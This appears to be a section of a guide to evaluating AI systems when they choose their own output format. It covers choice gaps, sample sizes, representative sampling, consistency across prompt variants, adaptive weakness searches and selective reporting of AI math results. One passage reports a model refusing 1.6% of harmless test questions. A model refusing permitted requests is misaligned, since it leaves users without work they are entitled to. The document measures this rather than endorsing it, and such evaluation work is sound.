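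People don't always choose what they said they would, and the free-choice half shows how often this happens. *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2019) uses this information to calculate the largest and smallest effects that would fit the data if people whose choices differed from their stated preferences could hold any opinion. It then narrows that range by assuming that, after reading the same article, people who say they would choose a source and people who actually choose it differ in their average opinions by no more than a set amount. *When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2025) proposes a design that estimates how the effect of a message varies with a person's inclination to choose it.

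Nearly all of these methods exist because researchers can't observe the same person both with and without having read an article. They can make that kind of comparison with a model, because each run starts from the same state. A tester can have the model write a message, a letter and a form about the same burst pipe, and score the form even if the model would never have chosen it. The tester then doesn't need stated preferences or the wide ranges that missing scores produce. Persuasion experiments are an exception. The model can argue in every format, but each person can only be persuaded once, so researchers still have to assign people at random.

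Running every condition also lets the tester measure the effect of the instruction itself, which the formula for the gap doesn't separate out. A model may write a worse letter when told to write one than when it chooses that format itself, just as models gave thinner answers when told not to use commas. To check, the tester takes each task's score from the condition that assigned the format the candidate had chosen freely, then averages these scores. If the average is 0.84 and the free-format score was 0.85, the instruction accounts for 0.01 of the gap, and matching accounts for 0.015 rather than 0.025. If the instruction accounts for a large part of the gap, the tester should try other wordings before concluding that the format caused it.

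A model may write a letter for a task in one run and a message for the same task in another. Running each task several times without fixing the format will show how stable the choice is.

### How many tasks the test needs

For each task, let d be the free-format score minus the weighted average of the assigned-format scores. The choice gap is the average of d over all n tasks, and its standard error is

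SE = s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of d. In the insurer's test, s is about 0.43 if the results in different formats are independent. With 200 tasks the standard error is 0.031, which gives a 95% interval for the gap of 0.19 to 0.31. In practice a task that is hard in one format is often hard in the others too, and the interval is then somewhat narrower.

Turning the formula round gives the number of tasks needed for a chosen margin of error:

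n = (1.96 × s/margin)²

| Margin of error | Tasks | Runs, with one free and three assigned |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 290 | 1,160 |
| ±0.03 | 800 | 3,200 |
| ±0.02 | 1,800 | 7,200 |

Some parts of the gap are easier to measure than others. With 200 tasks, the 0.225 from favouring easier formats has an interval of about 0.19 to 0.26, which is clearly above zero. The 0.025 from matching formats to tasks has an interval of about −0.03 to 0.08, and it would take roughly 1,100 tasks to tell an effect of that size from zero. A small test can therefore show that a system gains by sticking to messages, but it can seldom show whether the system has any skill at picking the right format.

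Adding runs with an assigned format improves the estimates much more than adding free runs. Assigning a form on all 200 tasks, instead of relying on the ten forms the candidate chose to write, cuts the standard error of its pass rate on forms from about 0.14 to 0.03. Running each task ten times in each format would reduce the noise from run to run, but not the uncertainty from sampling only 200 tasks.

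These intervals don't account for mistakes in the weights. If messages, letters and forms actually make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the insurer's work, the target score is 0.69 instead of 0.60 and the gap falls from 0.25 to 0.16. That 0.09 change is larger than the margin of error with 200 tasks. Publishing the score for each format lets another insurer weight the scores by its own shares.

### Representative design

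Choosing weights from real records follows an old argument in psychology. Egon Brunswik, an Austrian psychologist who worked at Berkeley from the 1930s, objected that experimenters took care to sample people but hardly thought about sampling situations. A study might test a hundred students on one carefully built arrangement of lights and then draw a conclusion about how people see. Brunswik argued that, statistically, such a study had sampled only one situation.

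Most experiments in Egon Brunswik's day used what he called systematic design, which varies one factor and holds the rest constant. This isolates a cause, but it can produce combinations of factors that never occur outside the laboratory, or separate factors that nearly always occur together. His alternative, representative design, draws situations at random from the environment to which the conclusion should apply. In a study published in 1944, he had a student stopped at irregular moments in her daily life and asked to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Her estimates followed the true sizes very closely, even though the objects were at many different distances. The study had only one subject but sampled a wide range of situations.

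The six steps above combine both designs. Running every task in every format is systematic, but it produces some absurd combinations, such as using a claim form to thank a customer for a kind letter. Weighting by records makes the result representative only of the mix of formats, and still assumes that tasks arriving in different formats are alike on average.

Task and format may be related. If the insurer uses forms mainly for floods, and floods are hard to assess, then the candidate's average on forms over all tasks overstates how well it would do on the forms the insurer actually uses. Sampling each task with its format from last year's records avoids this, and the average over these pairs is the best estimate of the target score. Testing every task in every format is still useful for finding out where the gap comes from.

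A representative sample includes few rare situations. A random sample of 200 claims may contain no case in which a wrong answer would make someone lose their home. A tester who cares about such cases should sample them more heavily, report them separately, and weight them in the average by how often they really occur. Records also go out of date. For example, an insurer may send more letters once AI writes them than it did when people had to.

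### Rewriting every entry in one style

When the aim is to compare systems with each other or with people, a tester can let the writers write freely and remove differences in style afterwards. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which compared 49 researchers with an AI system based on a model from that year. Every entry was a proposal for a study of language models, written to the same template. They had a language model rewrite all the proposals in one style and checked that the human ones had kept their content. They also matched each human proposal with an AI proposal on the same topic, such as multilingual models, so that neither side could gain by picking a fashionable subject more often.

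Expert reviewers, who didn't know the source, rated the AI's proposals as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the human proposals. Because style and topic were equalised, polish and choice of subject are unlikely to explain the difference. But equalising the format didn't remove the AI system's much greater freedom to choose what to submit. It generated about 4,000 ideas on each topic and submitted the ones that a ranking program placed highest, whereas each person submitted one.

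*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, tested whether good proposals lead to good research. The researchers randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. Reviewers then scored the papers. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

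The contest controlled the format of its proposals well, but a proposal is only a step towards finished research. If finished research is the target use, equalising the style of proposals makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make it predict the quality of that research. Rewriting can also make a test less representative. If the rewriter clarifies a muddled argument, the author gets credit for some of the rewriter's skill, and users who read the original text won't get that help. The ideas in this contest came from a model that is now old, so the result is weak evidence of how current systems compare with researchers, though the lesson for test design doesn't depend on the model.

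### Close variants and repeated tries

When a tester assigns a format, the wording of the instruction may skew the result by chance. To guard against this, the tester can write several close variants of each instruction and run each one several times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much changes in wording or presentation can affect a result. Its 544 prompts set tasks that are easy for most people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three versions that have different names, word order or visual layout but the same logic.

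Every model answered each prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four items out of c. A prompt with five correct answers out of six scores 83% on a single try but only 5/15, or 33%, for four in a row. The consistency score of a family is the product of these figures for its four prompts, so it estimates the chance of getting 16 answers right out of 16.

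| Model | One try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The best five models each score 96% to 98% on a single try but average 86% on consistency. Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on a single try and by 29 on consistency. The single-try score (left column) is the relevant one for someone who asks an occasional question, while an office that runs the same kind of request through a model all day has more reason to look at consistency (right column).

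About half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Only the second kind of failure is unreliability in the ordinary sense. If a model always solves three prompts in a family and always fails the fourth, the family scores zero, the same as if the model fails all four.

The variants were also less alike than the design assumes. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed answers, even though the researchers had checked that its logic matched the rest. If one variant of a format instruction accounts for most of the failures in this way, the tester should read the answers before concluding anything about the format.

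The main limitation of the scores is how the prompts were selected. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of a panel of leading models had failed it at least once, so the 86% figure probably understates how consistent these models are on everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the prompts were finished, so the selection did not target them directly, but newer models often share the weaknesses of older ones.

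The 86% also has no human baseline. People working without calculators got 90.8% of the original prompts right, but each person answered once and nobody answered the variants. If people made independent mistakes at that rate, they would get 16 out of 16 only 21% of the time. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows how strict the standard is.

Kelly and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families of similar tasks rather than single prompts, a method that suits any test with assigned formats. They did so because results within a family were correlated, at between 0.09 and 0.20 for the better models, so the 544 prompts carry about as much information as 340 to 430 unrelated ones. The insurer should do the same if its 200 tasks come from 50 claims.

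The other habit is to count missing answers and report how much they lower the score. Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. The study counts these refusals as failures, which gives the model a consistency of 63.0%. It also reports the figure without them, 67.4%, so readers can choose the one that fits their use.

### Searching for weak tasks

A list of formats drawn from records will include only what someone thought to record. Adaptive search looks for weaknesses nobody has listed. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, use a second model, called the profiler, to do the looking:

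1. The model under test answers an existing set of questions.
2. The profiler reads the questions, the answers and the model's reasoning, guesses at a pattern in the failures, and writes new questions to test the guess.
3. Software keeps the new questions that the model gets wrong and discards near-duplicates.
4. Another program groups what is left and describes each group in a sentence.

The models profiled are now old, but the findings show what kinds of weaknesses the method can find. On legal questions, o3-mini did poorly when the text relied heavily on hypothetical cases. On tests of truthfulness, it tended to make things up after a prompt repeated a false statement several times, while GPT-4o confused historical law with current law. An ordinary benchmark might contain a handful of such questions, too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

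The method produces good descriptions but unreliable scores. It keeps only the questions a model fails, so the failure rate on them means very little, and the result depends on how good the profiler is. In a test of whether a model's forecasts obey the rules of probability, the same GPT-4o had an inconsistency score of 0.33 when Llama 3.1 70B wrote the questions and 0.62 when DeepSeek-R1 did. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that scores on questions chosen to be hard for one model are difficult to interpret.

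A free-format score covers the tasks as a system prefers to do them, and adaptive search covers the tasks it does worst, so neither is a representative sample of the target use. Suppose a search finds that the insurer's candidate always fails on forms with two claimants. If these are 1% of all forms, and forms are a third of the work, the failure lowers the overall score by at most about 0.3 points out of 100. If they are a quarter of all forms, it could lower the score by more than 8 points. Evaluators can learn how common these forms are from the insurer's records, but not from the search.

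*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a model's weaknesses using only the questions in an existing benchmark. A language model labels each question with the ability it requires. Software then groups similar labels and repeatedly splits each group into smaller ones, forming a tree with single questions at the ends. The average accuracy at each branch shows where the tested model is weak. On one mathematics benchmark, for example, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes. The benchmark's overall score hides this difference.

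*EvalTree* flags a branch if accuracy on it is significantly below a threshold the user sets. But it can test many branches, and it doesn't correct for this. If 100 separate groups had a true accuracy exactly at the threshold, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about five of them by chance. Zeng and colleagues leave it to the user to allow for this when choosing the threshold. The lowest of many scores is usually too low, for the same reason that the best of Meta's 27 variants scored too high, so it is safer to find the weak branches with half the questions and measure them with the other half.

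A tree built from free-format answers can only sort what the system chose to write, so it would have no branch for claim forms if the system never wrote one. A tree works better on the assigned-format results, where it could show, for example, that the low average on forms comes mostly from forms with a table of costs. Developers can also use these findings to choose training data. In one experiment, training data aimed at the weaknesses that *EvalTree* found raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general. After such training, the tester needs new questions, because the old ones no longer represent everything the model might be given.

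### Lists ranked by an outside rule

Sometimes nobody can assign the tasks, because the work consists of whatever a system manages to achieve. Open problems in mathematics are the clearest current example. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Readers could not tell from the papers alone how many problems the model had attempted. It had attempted about 4,000, so the release covers 9% of them, and about 6% were solved in full. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. Solving hundreds of open problems is extraordinary at either rate, but estimating the chance that the model will solve the next one requires knowing how many it attempted.

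Evaluators can instead select tasks by a rule that neither the system nor its developer controls. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked which had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the highest total for a single year was four.

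Counterexamples are a minority of the AI results. Among the top 300 problems, they made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. OpenAI's release has a similar share, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results. This share matters because a single counterexample can disprove a conjecture that something is always true, and it may be easy to check once found, while a proof has to cover every case. If AI systems mostly picked problems with counterexamples, a long list of successes would overstate their ability to prove things.

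An outside ranking fixes which problems count, but not which ones anyone attempts. Every model may have failed on some of the unsolved problems in the top 100, while others may never have been given to a model. The figure of 32 therefore measures what AI and its users have achieved, and is only a lower bound on what the systems could do if someone assigned them all 100.

The choice of rule matters too. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. Leech and colleagues counted 90 of these 500 in OpenAI's release. ProofAtlas warns that its ranking is not an expert consensus and that nearby ranks are uncertain. Counting mentions of each problem avoids relying on a model's judgements but favours famous problems over important ones that few people have written about.

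A convenient rule can also bias a list unintentionally. The pilot set of open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* leans towards combinatorics and number theory because the organisation found the most problems with computer-checkable solutions in those fields. A high score on that set would be weaker evidence of ability in geometry. The insurer can bias its list in the same way if it leaves out letters because they are slow to grade.

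### A reporting checklist

A report on a test of this kind should state:

- the target use, who sets the format there, and the date and source of the records behind the weights;
- how the tester drew the tasks, including any rule that kept or dropped a task because of how a model did on it;
- the exact wording of each format instruction, with the number of variants and tries;
- the test setup, including tools, memory, length limits and reasoning effort;
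- how often the system chose each format when it was free to;
- the free-format score, the score in every assigned format, the weighted target score and the choice gap, each with an interval that allows for related tasks;
- the number of refusals, unfinished answers and unreadable outputs, and the scores with and without them;
- how many systems, variants or attempts the developer tried, including those that it did not publish;
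- any format in the target use that the test left out, and its share of the work.
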